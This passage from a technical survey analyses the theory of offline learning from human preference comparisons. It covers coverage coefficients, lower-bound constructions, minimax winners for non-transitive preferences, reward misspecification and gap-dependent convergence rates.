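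Their lower bound shows that the factor $H^2$ is necessary for scores. Even on a chain with one state per step, two actions, known transitions and a coverage coefficient of at most 2, the loss is at least a constant times $H^2/\sqrt n$. A rough calculation gives the same rate. If one action at each step is better by an unknown amount $\delta$, and a score between 0 and $H$ has noise of order $H$, the learner cannot detect any $\delta$ below about $H/\sqrt n$. A learner that chooses wrongly at a constant share of the $H$ steps then loses about $H\cdot H/\sqrt n$. With 20 steps and a million trajectories, $H^2/\sqrt n$ is 0.4, and the largest possible total is 20. According to Ren and Xie, learning to within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy takes of order $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories with one score each. The known lower bound with a reward for every step is $H^3/\varepsilon^2$.

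This guarantee is compatible with the example of Zhan and colleagues, in which the per-step coefficient is 2 and rewards are also sums of per-step rewards, yet no amount of data helps. Ren and Xie assume that a single Markov policy, whose choices depend only on the current state, produced the data. In the example, the state never changes, but the last action is always the opposite of the one before it. A Markov policy can produce this pattern only if it always makes the same two choices.

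This assumption matters at one step of the proof. Let $g$ be the error in the learner's estimate of each step's reward. The data limit the error in the total on trajectories like those in the data, but the learner needs to limit it on the comparator's trajectories. Ren and Xie use the inequality

$$\Big(\mathbb E_{\mathrm{cmp}}\Big[\sum_h g_h\Big]\Big)^2\ \le\ H\,C_{\mathrm{st}}\ \mathbb E_{\mu}\Big[\Big(\sum_h g_h\Big)^2\Big].$$

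With one state, a Markov policy makes independent choices at different steps, so the variance of the total error is the sum of the variances $v_h$ of the step errors. If $m$ is the average total error, the expectation on the right is $m^2+\sum_h v_h$. Switching from the data to the comparator changes the average error at step $h$ by at most $\sqrt{(C_{\mathrm{st}}-1)v_h}$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the comparator's squared total error is at most $1+H(C_{\mathrm{st}}-1)\le HC_{\mathrm{st}}$ times the right-hand expectation. The coverage factor therefore grows linearly in $H$ rather than exponentially.

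Let $g$ be the difference between the two reward functions, which is $+1$ for action 1 and $-1$ for action 2. In the data of Zhan and colleagues, these errors cancel within both trajectories, so the right-hand side is zero. The left-hand side is 4 for the policy that always takes action 1. The errors cannot cancel in every trajectory if actions are chosen independently at each step, because errors that vary at each step then make the total vary too.

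If we keep the same action frequencies but make the choices independent, each of the four trajectories appears a quarter of the time, and one comparison in eight is between "1, 1" and "2, 2". In problem A, "1, 1" wins 88% of these comparisons, and in problem B it loses 88%, so a few hundred comparisons are enough to tell the problems apart. With 20 steps, the trajectory with all 1s has a probability of less than one in a million. The learner can still identify the best trajectory without seeing it, because it needs to estimate only 20 differences in reward, one for each step, and half of all comparisons involve different actions at any given step. If the reference vector is the average feature vector in the data, $\Lambda^2$ is 10 for the policy that always takes action 1, while $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$ is 1,048,576.

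Data from a mixture of sources can easily violate the Markov assumption, even when each source is a Markov policy. The example of Zhan and colleagues would result from pooling the records of two policies, one that always plays "1, 2" and another that always plays "2, 1".

The guarantee also needs rewards that add up. Ren and Xie consider an all-or-nothing outcome, which is 1 if every step succeeds and 0 otherwise. They construct problems indexed by a hidden sequence of $H$ binary digits, with known transitions and a per-step coefficient of at most 2. For every learner, the average loss on one of them is at least

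$$\tfrac14\left(1-n\,2^{1-H}\right).$$

Suppose that only one sequence of actions succeeds and that actions in the data are chosen uniformly at random. Each trajectory then succeeds with probability $2^{-H}$, and a failure rules out only one sequence. With 20 steps, the loss is at least 1/8 until there are 262,144 trajectories, and each further step doubles that number. The required sample size can therefore be exponential in $H$ even when the per-step coefficient is small. This fills the gap left by the two constructions of Zhan and colleagues, but only for rewards that are not sums of per-step rewards.

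Ren and Xie point out that training on mathematical reasoning often uses this kind of outcome, because a proof with one wrong step fails. The lower bound applies when successes are exponentially rare in the data. But a model that already solves a problem in 10% of its attempts produces many successful trajectories, and a learner can copy one of them.

### What this means for text written token by token

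For a language model, the natural state is the prompt plus all the text generated so far. The Markov assumption always holds with this state. Any distribution over responses can be expressed as next-token probabilities given each possible prefix, so even data pooled from several models can be treated as the output of one Markov policy.

Per-step coverage then no longer has an advantage over per-trajectory coverage, because the two coefficients are equal. At the last token, the state and the action together make up the whole response, so $C_{\mathrm{st}}$ is at least $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$. It is no larger, because the probability of a beginning is the sum of the probabilities of its continuations, and the ratio of two such sums cannot exceed the largest ratio for a single response. The guarantee of Ren and Xie still applies, but its $C_{\mathrm{st}}$ is the coefficient for complete responses.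 Small differences per token multiply, so if the comparator gives every token of a 200-token response a probability 10% higher than the data distribution does, that response is about 190 million times as likely under the comparator.

A coarser state makes the coefficient smaller. For example, one could describe a response by a few features, such as whether it includes a worked example and whether it ends with a summary, and assume that each feature adds its own amount to the reward. Every option may then be common in the data. But the model's choices also depend on earlier text that these features leave out, so the data are no longer Markov in the coarser state.

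Suppose that half the responses contain a worked example and no summary, the other half contain a summary and no example, and people like both kinds equally. The comparisons would look the same whether readers wanted both elements or neither. This is a text version of Zhan and colleagues' example. Collecting more responses of the same two kinds would never settle which is true, but a modest number of responses with both elements or neither would. A developer who relies on a coarse description of responses therefore needs to check how often features occur together in the data, because their separate frequencies are a poor guide to what can be learned from the comparisons.

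## What if people's preferences do not come from a single reward?

Some preferences do not fit the Bradley–Terry model, because no single reward per answer can reproduce them. Suppose a third of readers rank three answers in the order 1, 2, 3, another third 2, 3, 1, and the rest 3, 1, 2. Two thirds of readers then prefer answer 1 to answer 2, two thirds prefer 2 to 3, and two thirds prefer 3 to 1. Each reader is consistent, but a reward that fit the majority would have to fall from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1, which is impossible. According to *REBEL* (2024), such cycles come from pooling different groups of people, or from people who judge different pairs by different features, and they become much more likely as the number of possible answers grows.

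A general preference model does not assume a reward and allows any win probabilities $P(a\succ b)$ for each prompt, provided that $P(a\succ b)+P(b\succ a)=1$. For a prompt with 1,000 responses, it has 499,500 free parameters, while the Bradley–Terry model has 999.

How much this matters for language models is unsettled. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) point out in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* that Bradley–Terry reward models predict only about 70% of choices, but noise in people's judgements could also explain that. They also trained a reward model and a pairwise preference model from the same starting model and the same data. When both started from LLaMA3-8B, the pairwise model was right on 94.8% of reasoning tests and the reward model on 87.8%. In the other categories they were within 2 points of each other. A model that reads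 both answers side by side might gain this advantage even if the preferences contain no cycles, so the experiment is weak evidence that cycles are common.

### The policy that no other policy beats

When preferences form a cycle, there may be no best response, but there is still a best policy in a useful sense. Let $P(\pi\succ\pi')$ be the probability that a response from $\pi$ beats a response from $\pi'$, averaged over prompts. The minimax winner is the policy whose worst match-up is as good as possible:

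$$\pi_{\mathrm{MW}}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\pi'}\ P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

Suppose response 1 beats response 2 in 60% of comparisons, 2 beats 3 in 70%, and 3 beats 1 in 80%. A policy that always gives the same response loses to some other policy at least 60% of the time. The minimax winner gives responses 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities 1/3, 1/2 and 1/6. Against response 1 it wins with probability $\frac13\cdot0.5+\frac12\cdot0.4+\frac16\cdot0.8=0.5$. It also wins half the time against responses 2 and 3, so no mixture of the three can beat it more than half the time.

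If the learner may use any policy, a minimax winner always exists and wins at least half of its comparisons against every opponent. *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) calls it the von Neumann winner and contrasts it with the Borda winner, the response that does best against a random opponent. The Borda winner can change when someone adds copies of an existing response. In the example, responses 2 and 3 tie for Borda winner, but adding a copy of response 1 makes response 3 the winner, and adding a copy of response 3 makes response 2 the winner. This is a drawback for language models, which can phrase the same answer in many ways. Adding copies changes only how the minimax winner splits its probability among them.

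Policies can beat each other in a cycle even when preferences come from a single reward. In an example from *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), the responses are the numbers 1 to 9 and the larger number always wins. One policy picks at random from 2, 4 and 9, another from 1, 6 and 8, and a third from 3, 5 and 7. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each with probability 5/9. If the learner can only mix these three policies, the minimax winner mixes them equally. If it can give any response, the minimax winner always answers 9. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the minimax winner among all policies likewise always gives the response with the highest reward.

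Without a reward, a learned policy's loss has to be defined differently. Let $\ell(a,b)=2P(a\succ b)-1$ be the margin of $a$ over $b$, which is −1 if $a$ always loses and 1 if it always wins. The standard measure is the duality gap, which here equals twice the margin of the strongest challenger over the learned policy. It is 0 for a minimax winner and 2 for a policy that some challenger always beats. A gap of 1/2 means the strongest challenger wins 62.5% of the time.

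### Two problems with the same data and different winners

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, prove that data covering the minimax winner is not enough to find it. Their construction has two problems with the same prompt and four responses. Responses 1, 2 and 3 tie with each other in both problems, and response 4 never appears in the data.

| Response | Share of the data | Against response 4 in problem A | Against response 4 in problem B |
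|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1/C$ | wins half the time | always loses |
| 2 | $1/C$ | always loses | wins half the time |
| 3 | $1-2/C$ | always wins | always loses |

Response 1 is a minimax winner in problem A because it ties with every response, and response 2 is one in problem B for the same reason. Each winner has a coverage coefficient of $C$, which can be any number that is at least 2. At $C=2$ the data contain only responses 1 and 2 in equal shares, which gives the coefficient of 2 in the theorem.

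Both responses in each pair come from the data distribution, so every comparison is a fair coin toss in both problems. The learner therefore cannot tell which problem is the real one, however much data it has. A richer or better-chosen model class would not help, because the learner already knows that one of these two preference models is correct.

Let the learned policy give the four responses with probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_4$. In problem A, response 4 has a margin of $p_2-p_3$ over this policy and response 3 has a margin of $p_4$. In problem B, the strongest challenger is response 4, with a margin of $p_1+p_3$. The duality gaps are therefore

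$$G_A=2\max(p_2-p_3,\ p_4,\ 0),\qquad G_B=2(p_1+p_3).$$

The maximum of two numbers is at least their average, so $G_A\ge p_2-p_3+p_4$. Adding $G_B$ gives

$$G_A+G_B\ \ge\ 2p_1+p_2+p_3+p_4\ =\ 1+p_1\ \ge\ 1.$$

Every learner therefore has an average gap of at least 1/2 on at least one of the two problems. The policy with probabilities 0, 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4 has an average gap of exactly 1/2 on both, so the bound is tight for this pair.

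Huang and colleagues state the weaker bound of 1/8. They show that the gaps add up to at least 1/2, then use the Bretagnolle–Huber inequality, which loses another factor of 2 here because the data are identical. One case of their proof also uses a threshold of 1/2 where it should use 1/4, but the result still holds.

The construction does not need extreme preferences. If "always" were replaced with "60% of the time", the lower bound on the gap would be 0.1 instead of 1/2, and it still would not shrink with more data. Neither problem contains a full cycle. In problem A, response 3 beats 4 and 4 beats 2, but 2 and 3 tie. The construction only needs preferences that break the rule that two evenly matched responses do equally well against a third.

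### Why the learner must know the challengers

When preferences come from a single reward, a pessimistic learner can ignore an unseen response, because that response does not change the value of any other. In a preference game, an unseen response might beat the response the learner chooses. Whether response 1 is a good choice depends on how it fares against response 4, and the data contain no comparison between them.

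Pessimism does not help here. For each single response in the example, one of the two problems contains an opponent that always beats it, so all four responses have the same worst-case value. A pessimistic learner that considers mixtures picks the policy above, which has a gap of 1/2 on both problems. No learner can guarantee a smaller gap, and more data does not reduce it.

Under the Bradley–Terry model, the same data would be enough to find an optimal response. Three responses that tie with each other must have the same reward, so response 4 is either better than all of them or better than none. If it were better than all of them, it would be the only optimal response, but single-policy coverage requires an optimal response to be in the data, and response 4 is not. Responses 1, 2 and 3 are therefore all optimal, and the learner can pick any of them. Zhu and colleagues showed, in their guarantee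 for comparisons, that pessimism with single-policy coverage is enough for Bradley–Terry rewards in general.

If the data cover the winner well, a learner can still limit its losses by copying the data distribution. When the winner has a coverage coefficient of $C$, copying the data amounts to following the winner with probability $1/C$ and some other policy otherwise. A challenger wins at most half of its comparisons against the winner and at most all of them against the other policy, so it beats the learner at most $1-\frac{1}{2C}$ of the time. That is 75% for $C=2$ and about 55% for $C=1.1$. The constant loss therefore disappears as $C$ approaches 1, when the data come almost entirely from the winner.

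### The origin in two-player games

The idea comes from two-player games with opposed interests. *When is Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Game Solvable?* (Cui and Du, 2022) studies games in which the players act at the same time, one seeking a high reward and the other a low one. The goal is to find a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by switching alone. In the example that proves the paper's lower bound, the first player chooses a row and the second a column.

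| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Row 2 | 0 in game A, 1 in game B | 0.75 |

The equilibrium is row 1, column 1 in game A and row 2, column 2 in game B. The data contain only the three cells that are the same in both games, in equal shares. They therefore cover each game's equilibrium well, with a coefficient of 3, but the learner cannot tell the games apart. Whatever strategies it picks, the duality gaps on the two games add up to at least 0.5, so at least one gap is 0.25 or more, no matter how much data there are.

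In game A, the missing cell would show whether the first player gains by moving to row 2 while the second player stays in column 1, and so whether the equilibrium holds. Cui and Du call the condition that rules out such gaps unilateral concentration. It requires the data to cover every pair of strategies in which at least one player uses its equilibrium strategy. If the equilibrium is a single cell, the data must cover that cell's whole row and column. Cui and Du prove that no weaker coverage condition is enough in general, because a class that allows a single uncovered deviation contains the two games above.

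Huang and colleagues could not reuse this example, because preferences have more structure than an arbitrary table. Both players choose from the same list of responses, each response ties with itself, and a win for one response is a loss for the other. A table with two responses therefore has only one unknown number, which the learner can estimate if both responses appear in independently drawn pairs. So the uncertainty has to come from an unseen response, and that response must not be a safe choice. That is why their construction needs response 3. Without it, no response would beat response 4 in either problem, so a learner could always answer 4 and lose nothing. Response 1 is not needed. If the data contain only responses 2 and 3 in equal shares, response 3 is a winner in problem A and response 2 is a winner in problem B, both with a coefficient of 2, and the calculation of the gaps still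 works with $p_1=0$.

### What stronger coverage buys

Cui and Du also give an algorithm that works under unilateral concentration. It uses pessimistic estimates for each player, which means low estimates of the reward for the player who wants a high reward and high estimates for the opponent. For $S$ states, $H$ steps, $A$ and $B$ actions for the two players, and $n$ recorded episodes, the duality gap is at most of order

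$$\sqrt{\frac{C_{\mathrm{uni}}\,SAB\,H^3}{n}},$$

up to logarithmic factors and once $n$ is large enough. Here $C_{\mathrm{uni}}$ is the largest ratio between the frequency of a situation under any of the pairs that the condition covers and its frequency in the data. Cui and Du leave open whether the factor $AB$ is necessary. It arises because an equilibrium may mix several actions, and it disappears in games where the players take turns. Minimax winners often mix too, so the question matters for preferences.

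*Pessimistic Minimax Value Iteration* (2022), written at the same time as Cui and Du's paper, extends the condition to games with linear features. It replaces the uncertainty that Jin and colleagues measure for the best policy with the largest uncertainty over all opponents that an equilibrium strategy could face. *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the condition to comparison data, proving that covering only the equilibrium is insufficient and that covering all deviations by a single player is enough.

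When both responses in each pair are drawn independently from one model $\mu$, unilateral coverage requires the data to cover every response, which is the all-policy coverage that pessimism was supposed to make unnecessary. The unilateral coefficient is the winner's coefficient times that of the worst-covered challenger. Suppose response 2 is the winner in the first section's example and the learner ignores response 4. The winner's coefficient is 10 and that of response 3, the rarest remaining challenger, is 1,000, so $C_{\mathrm{uni}}=10{,}000$. With response 4 included, $C_{\mathrm{uni}}$ is infinite.

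Huang and colleagues prove a guarantee under a weaker condition. Their algorithm first fits a preference model to the $n$ labelled comparisons. It then improves a policy over many rounds of self-play, in which the reward of a response is its estimated margin over the current policy, and a penalty keeps the policy near the reference policy. The output is the average of the policies from all rounds. For any number $C\ge1$, let $\Pi_C$ be the set of policies whose $\chi^2$-divergence from the reference policy, another measure of poor coverage, is at most $C$ on every prompt. The duality gap is then at most of order

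$$\Delta_C+\frac{C}{\sqrt n},$$

apart from logarithmic factors and a similar term for the $m$ unlabelled pairs that the algorithm also uses. The term $\Delta_C$ is the difference between the margin of the strongest challenger overall and that of the strongest challenger in $\Pi_C$. The bound holds for every $C$, so the best trade-off applies. It also requires that the preference model class contains the truth and that the policy class contains the solution of each round.

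This condition requires only that the data cover some challenger nearly as strong as the strongest one. A rare response does no harm if a common response beats the learned policy by almost as much. In the example with four responses, the data cover no challenger nearly as strong as response 4, so $\Delta_C$ stays large, as the lower bound requires. The condition also depends on the policy the algorithm outputs, and a developer cannot check it from the data alone because it concerns challengers missing from the data.

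Real data probably satisfy neither condition. Ye and colleagues, whose guarantee needs a similar coverage of challengers, cite a training run in which the average ratio of a response's probability under the new policy to its probability under the initial one exceeded $e^{25}$, about 72 billion. They also measured an average KL divergence of 456 between the answers of two small Gemma models, one of which was to supply the data for the other. These figures describe raw probabilities of long texts, so they probably overstate the difficulty for a preference model that generalises across similar answers. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) nonetheless treats poor coverage of the response space as a basic obstacle for any algorithm that searches for a Nash policy among samples from a reference model. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a guarantee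 for general preferences under single-policy coverage, but with a KL penalty, which changes the target as well as the algorithm.

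## Which assumptions about the reward do the constructions need?

Allowing preferences that no single reward can produce enlarges the set of problems a learner might face, which makes the lower bounds stronger. Assumptions about the reward shrink that set, and some of them weaken the bounds or remove them altogether. For preferences that do come from one reward, all the constructions so far share four assumptions:

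- *A rich class of rewards.* The class contains two rewards that agree, or nearly agree, on every difference people judged but disagree about whether the rare response is the best.
- *A comparator that depends on the unknown reward.* The learner competes with the policy that is best under the true reward, so it does not know in advance which policy that is.
- *A fixed data distribution.* The learner cannot ask for more comparisons of the rare response.
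- *Worst-case loss.* The bound concerns the problem in the class on which the learner does worst.

In the two-response problem, the rare response is better or worse than the common one by $\delta$. If the class contained only the "plus" problem, where the rare response is better, the learner could always give that response and lose nothing. A learner that knew the comparator in advance could copy it, and one that could collect more comparisons could find out which response is better. The two assumptions about the reward itself are that the class contains both problems and that the learner is judged on the worse of them.

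Kim and colleagues prove their bound for the richest possible class of rewards. Response $i$ has a feature vector with a 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere, so each response's reward can vary independently, and learning about one response reveals nothing about another.

### Coverage relative to a class of rewards

Zhan and colleagues define a coverage coefficient that depends on the class $\mathcal G$ of rewards the learner considers possible. Let $r^\star$ be the true reward, $r$ a candidate from the class, and $g=r^\star-r$ the candidate's error. Each comparison sets a trajectory $\tau$ from a distribution $\mu_0$ against a trajectory $\tau'$ from $\mu_1$. The reward-class coefficient of a comparator is

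$$C_r=\max\left\{0,\ \sup_{r\in\mathcal G}\frac{\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\pi_{\mathrm{cmp}}}[g(\tau)]-\mathbb E_{\tau'\sim\nu}[g(\tau')]}{\sqrt{\mathbb E_{\tau\sim\mu_0,\,\tau'\sim\mu_1}\big[(g(\tau)-g(\tau'))^2\big]}}\right\}.$$

The learner may choose the distribution $\nu$, which plays the same role as the reference vector $v$ in feature coverage. As with $\Lambda$, the ratio measures the error in the comparator's value relative to the typical error in the differences that people judged. For linear rewards, the coefficient is at most $\Lambda$, and it equals $\Lambda$ if the class allows errors in every direction.

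The coefficient is never larger than the square root of the per-trajectory coefficient $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$ when $\nu=\mu_1$. In that case the numerator is the average of $g(\tau)-g(\tau')$ with $\tau$ from the comparator and $\tau'$ from $\mu_1$. By Jensen's inequality, its square is at most the average of $(g(\tau)-g(\tau'))^2$. Drawing $\tau$ from the comparator instead of $\mu_0$ multiplies the average of any non-negative quantity by at most $C_{\mathrm{tr}}$, so

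$$C_r\le\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{tr}}}.$$

If the class contains every possible reward, the coefficient comes close to this limit. For a comparator that always gives the same response, $C_r^2$ equals $C$ when every comparison is against the same opponent, and $(C-1)/2$ when both responses are drawn independently from $\mu$.

The coefficient can be much smaller because the supremum is taken only over errors that the class allows. Suppose one response makes up 0.1% of the data and another 10%. A candidate that is wrong by 1 about the rare response alone gives a ratio of about 22. If every candidate that is wrong about the rare response is wrong by the same amount about the common one, the ratio is about 2.1, because comparisons involving the common response quickly reveal the error.

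The coefficient is zero when $\nu$ is the comparator's distribution. The pessimistic learner of Zhan and colleagues maximises its worst-case advantage over $\nu$, and $\nu$ has zero advantage over itself under every reward. If $\nu$ is the data distribution, the learned policy is therefore at least as good as the data on average, with high probability.

*Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) proves a guarantee of this kind for a method that trains the policy directly on comparisons. Its bound on the loss has order $1/\sqrt N$ and grows with the square of the coefficient, whereas the bound of Zhan and colleagues grows linearly with it. Both guarantees assume realisability, meaning that the true reward belongs to the class.

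### An unseen response that the data still determine

In the earlier example, every response contained either a worked example or a summary, but never both, so the comparisons could not show whether readers wanted both. Adding plain answers, which contain neither, changes what we can learn from the comparisons.

| Response | Worked example | Summary | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no | no | all of them |
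| 2 | yes | no | half, against response 1 |
| 3 | no | yes | half, against response 1 |
| 4 | yes | yes | none |

Response 4 never appears in the data, so its coverage coefficient is infinite. But if each element adds its own amount to the reward, response 4's advantage over response 1 is the sum of the advantages of responses 2 and 3, which people did judge. With response 1 as the reference, $\Lambda$ is 2.

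Suppose the worked example adds 0.5 and the summary adds 0.3. With 10,000 comparisons, the standard error of each estimate is about 0.03, and that of their sum is about 0.04. The learner can confidently conclude that response 4 is best, although nobody judged it. The four-response problem of Zhu and colleagues also had an unseen best response.

Adding one feature that only response 4 has changes $\Lambda$ from 2 to infinity. The feature represents an extra effect of including both elements, which might be positive if they complement each other or negative if the answer becomes too long. Its weight does not affect any reward difference that people judged. Suppose responses 1, 2 and 3 earn 0, 0.5 and 0.3. In problem A the extra effect is $+0.2$, so response 4 earns 1. In problem B it is $-0.8$, so response 4 earns 0. A learner that gives response 4 with probability $p$ loses at least $0.5(1-p)$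 in problem A and at least $0.5p$ in problem B. Its loss is therefore at least 0.25 in one of them, however many comparisons it has.

In *On the Exponential Convergence for Offline RLHF with Pairwise Comparisons*, Chen and Tan turn this into a general condition for linear rewards. They call a problem consistent if the feature difference between any two responses to the same prompt is a linear combination of the feature differences that people compared. They state that for every inconsistent problem, there is a second problem with the same features and comparisons such that no algorithm's loss shrinks to zero on both.

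The lower bound is consistent with the guarantees for single-policy coverage. The data may cover the best response in the construction's first problem, but they do not cover the best response in the second. The construction also requires that an unseen response could have a higher reward than the covered ones. This is impossible if the comparisons already show that some response earns the maximum reward the learner knows to be possible.

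### When the assumed class is slightly wrong

In the example, a developer cannot justify the additive assumption by checking it on held-out comparisons. The labels follow the same distribution regardless of the extra effect of combining the two elements, so the additive model passes equally often whether response 4 is excellent or worthless.

A developer can test additivity only on the responses in the data. If there are ten possible elements and many responses combine two of them, the developer could check whether the effects of paired elements add up, but would still have to assume that the result extends to responses with three or more. Ren and Xie's guarantee for trajectory comparisons relies on a similar assumption, that rewards add up over steps, which their all-or-nothing problems violate.

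A small violation can cause a much larger loss. Suppose the four responses have these true rewards:

| Response | True reward | Closest additive reward | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.15 | −0.05 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.75 | +0.05 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.06 | +0.05 |
| 4 | 0.61 | 0.66 | −0.05 |

An additive reward fits all four responses to within 0.05. With unlimited data, the learner finds that the worked example adds 0.70 and the summary adds 0.01, so it predicts a reward of 0.81 for response 4 and chooses it. The true reward of response 4 is 0.61, which is 0.19 less than that of response 2.

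If the additive class is wrong by at most $\epsilon$ on every response, the prediction for response 4 can be off by $4\epsilon$. With $k$ elements, each compared only on its own with the plain response, the prediction for the response containing all of them can be off by $2k\epsilon$. With ten elements and $\epsilon=0.05$, this error can be as large as the whole reward range from 0 to 1.

Coverage in the original sense is more robust, because the inequality $C_r\le\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{tr}}}$ holds for any error function $g$, whether or not the class contains the true reward. If the best-fitting reward has a root-mean-square error of $\epsilon$ on the judged differences, its error on the comparator relative to the data is at most $\sqrt{C_{\mathrm{tr}}}\,\epsilon$. Even with $\epsilon=0.01$, the error on a response that makes up 0.1% of the data can reach about 0.22. The error on an unseen response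 has no limit unless the developer assumes one.

### Gaps between the best response and the rest

The constructions also need rewards that are close together, since the reward gap in the hard pair shrinks as the data grow. On a fixed problem with a unique best response, the loss can fall exponentially with the amount of data.

Chen and Tan prove this for linear rewards with an algorithm they call RL-LOW. For each pair of responses that people compared, the algorithm computes the share of wins, limits it to the range that the known bound on rewards allows, and converts it into an estimated reward difference. The limit prevents a lucky run of wins from producing an extreme estimate. To estimate the difference between any two responses $i$ and $j$, the algorithm writes their feature difference as a weighted sum of the compared differences. It chooses the weights that minimise $\sum_q u_q^2/N_q$,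 a proxy for the variance of the estimate, where $u_q$ is the weight on compared pair $q$ and $N_q$ is that pair's share of the data. It then returns the response that is at least as good as all others by these estimates.

The smallest possible value of the sum equals $\Lambda^2$ for the difference between $i$ and $j$. For a suboptimal response $i$, let $\Lambda_i$ be the feature coverage of its difference from the best response to the same prompt and $\Delta_i$ the gap in reward. The hardness of the problem is

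$$H=\max_i\frac{\Lambda_i^2}{\Delta_i^2},$$

where the maximum also runs over prompts. For every consistent problem and all sufficiently large $n$, the average loss after $n$ comparisons is at most $e^{-n/(c_1H)}$, where $c_1$ depends only on the bound on the rewards.

A two-response example illustrates the difference from the worst-case rate. Suppose the rare response makes up 1% of the data, its reward differs from the common one's by 0.1, and the two responses in each pair are drawn independently. Then $H$ is about 5,050. The table gives a normal approximation to the loss of a learner that picks whichever response wins more of their direct comparisons.

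| Comparisons | Loss when the gap is 0.1 | Loss at the worst gap for this amount of data |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.024 | 0.024 |
| 100,000 | 0.0013 | 0.0076 |
| 1,000,000 | about $10^{-13}$ | 0.0024 |

At 10,000 comparisons, the worst gap is almost exactly 0.1. With more data, the worst gap shrinks, and a problem with a gap of 0.1 becomes easy.

Chen and Tan also prove a matching lower bound for problems in which one response is at least four times as hard to rule out as any other, as measured by $\Lambda_i^2/\Delta_i^2$. For each such problem there is another with the same features and comparisons, a different reward, and a hardness between $H$ and $8H$. For large $n$, every algorithm's losses on the two problems add up to at least $e^{-n/(c_2H)}$, so no algorithm can improve the dependence on $H$ for all consistent problems at once. The match holds only up to the constants $c_1$ and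 $c_2$, which may differ greatly. When rewards lie between $-R$ and $R$, the upper and lower bounds that Chen and Tan use for the KL divergence differ by a factor of $e^{6R}$, or about 400 for $R=1$.

*Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (Kang, 2026) obtains an exponential rate for the ordinary method of fitting a reward model and choosing its top response, without pessimism. The theorem requires a minimum gap between the best response and all others under every reward in the class, not just the true one.

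This condition is very restrictive. Two rewards that differ by less than half the minimum gap on every response have the same best response. In a class with continuously varying parameters, such as a linear model or a neural network, one can move from any reward to any other in steps smaller than that. All the rewards would then share the same best responses, and there would be nothing to learn. The theorem is informative only for classes that fall into separate pieces, such as a finite list of candidate rewards. Chen and Tan's result does not have this limitation because it needs a gap only in the true problem.

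Real prompts probably vary, with a clear best answer for some and near-ties for others. Zhan and colleagues handle this with a soft margin in their analysis of comparisons between single actions. Under the optimal policy, the probability that an action falls short of the best one by more than zero but less than $\alpha$ must be at most $(\alpha/\alpha_0)^\beta$ for some constants $\alpha_0$ and $\beta$. A larger $\beta$ means fewer near-ties, and $\beta=\infty$ means that no gap is smaller than $\alpha_0$. The loss of their greedy algorithm then has order

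$$\left(\frac{C_{\mathrm{act}}}{N}\right)^{\beta/(\beta+2)},$$

apart from factors for the horizon, the number of actions, the class of functions and how lopsided the comparisons are. $C_{\mathrm{act}}$ is their coverage coefficient for action comparisons. The rate is $1/N$ for $\beta=\infty$ and $1/\sqrt N$ for $\beta=2$. If gaps are spread evenly between 0 and 1, $\beta$ is 1 and the rate is only $N^{-1/3}$, which is slower than the usual worst-case rate. The bound is probably loose in simple cases, because the two-response problem has a faster rate when its gap is spread evenly, as a calculation below shows.

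Gaps also help when the learner sees a reward at every step. For sequential problems with linear structure, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues prove an upper bound proportional to $1/(\Delta K)$, up to logarithmic factors, where $K$ is the number of episodes and $\Delta$ is the smallest gap. Their lower bound has the same dependence on $K$ and $\Delta$, but the hard problem behind it may change with $K$, so it does not rule out exponential rates on a fixed problem. Under further conditions on the features, they show that the learned policy is exactly optimal with high probability once $K$ passes a threshold, which increases as the gap shrinks.

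None of these results helps with a response whose relative reward the data do not determine. A larger gap makes each relevant comparison more informative, but without any such comparisons the total information is still zero. In the hardness $H$, an uncovered difference makes $\Lambda_i$ infinite no matter how large $\Delta_i$ is. In the added-feature example, the best response is ahead by at least 0.2 in both problems, but a learner that knew this would still lose at least 0.25 on one of them.

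Low coverage causes a milder version of the same problem. Suppose the rare response makes up 1 in 1,000 responses, its reward is 0.5 higher or lower than the common one's, and the data contain 1,000 comparisons. The rare response is missing from the data about 13.5% of the time, and the learner then has to guess which response is better. The learner's average loss on one of the two problems is therefore at least 0.034.

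The theorems differ in how they treat missing responses. Chen and Tan exclude inconsistent problems, Zhan and colleagues assume a finite $C_{\mathrm{act}}$, and Nguyen-Tang and colleagues assume that the data cover an optimal policy. Kang defines the best response as the best one the reference policy can produce, so a better response that the policy cannot produce does not count towards the loss.

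### Average loss under a prior

The last assumption is that the learner is judged by its worst-case loss. The alternative is to place a probability distribution over rewards, called a prior, and judge the learner by its average loss. The learner updates the prior with the data to get a posterior. Its choice does not affect the reward of the true best response, so it minimises its average loss by choosing the response with the highest posterior mean reward.

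In the two-response problem, averaging improves the rate. Let the gap $\delta$ have a symmetric prior with density $p(\delta)$, and let $m$ be the number of direct comparisons, about $2N/C$. For a given $\delta$, a learner that picks the more frequent winner errs with probability of about $\Phi(-|\delta|\sqrt m/2)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. For large $m$, the average loss is

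$$\int|\delta|\,\Phi\!\left(-\frac{|\delta|\sqrt m}{2}\right)p(\delta)\,d\delta\ \approx\ \frac{2p(0)}{m}\ \approx\ p(0)\,\frac CN.$$

Averaging over the prior reduces the loss from order $\sqrt{C/N}$ in the worst case to order $C/N$. Only gaps of order $1/\sqrt m$ are hard, the prior gives them a probability of order $1/\sqrt m$, and the loss at each is of order $1/\sqrt m$. If $\delta$ is uniform between −1 and 1 and $C=100$, the average loss after a million comparisons is about 0.00005, compared with 0.0024 at the worst gap.

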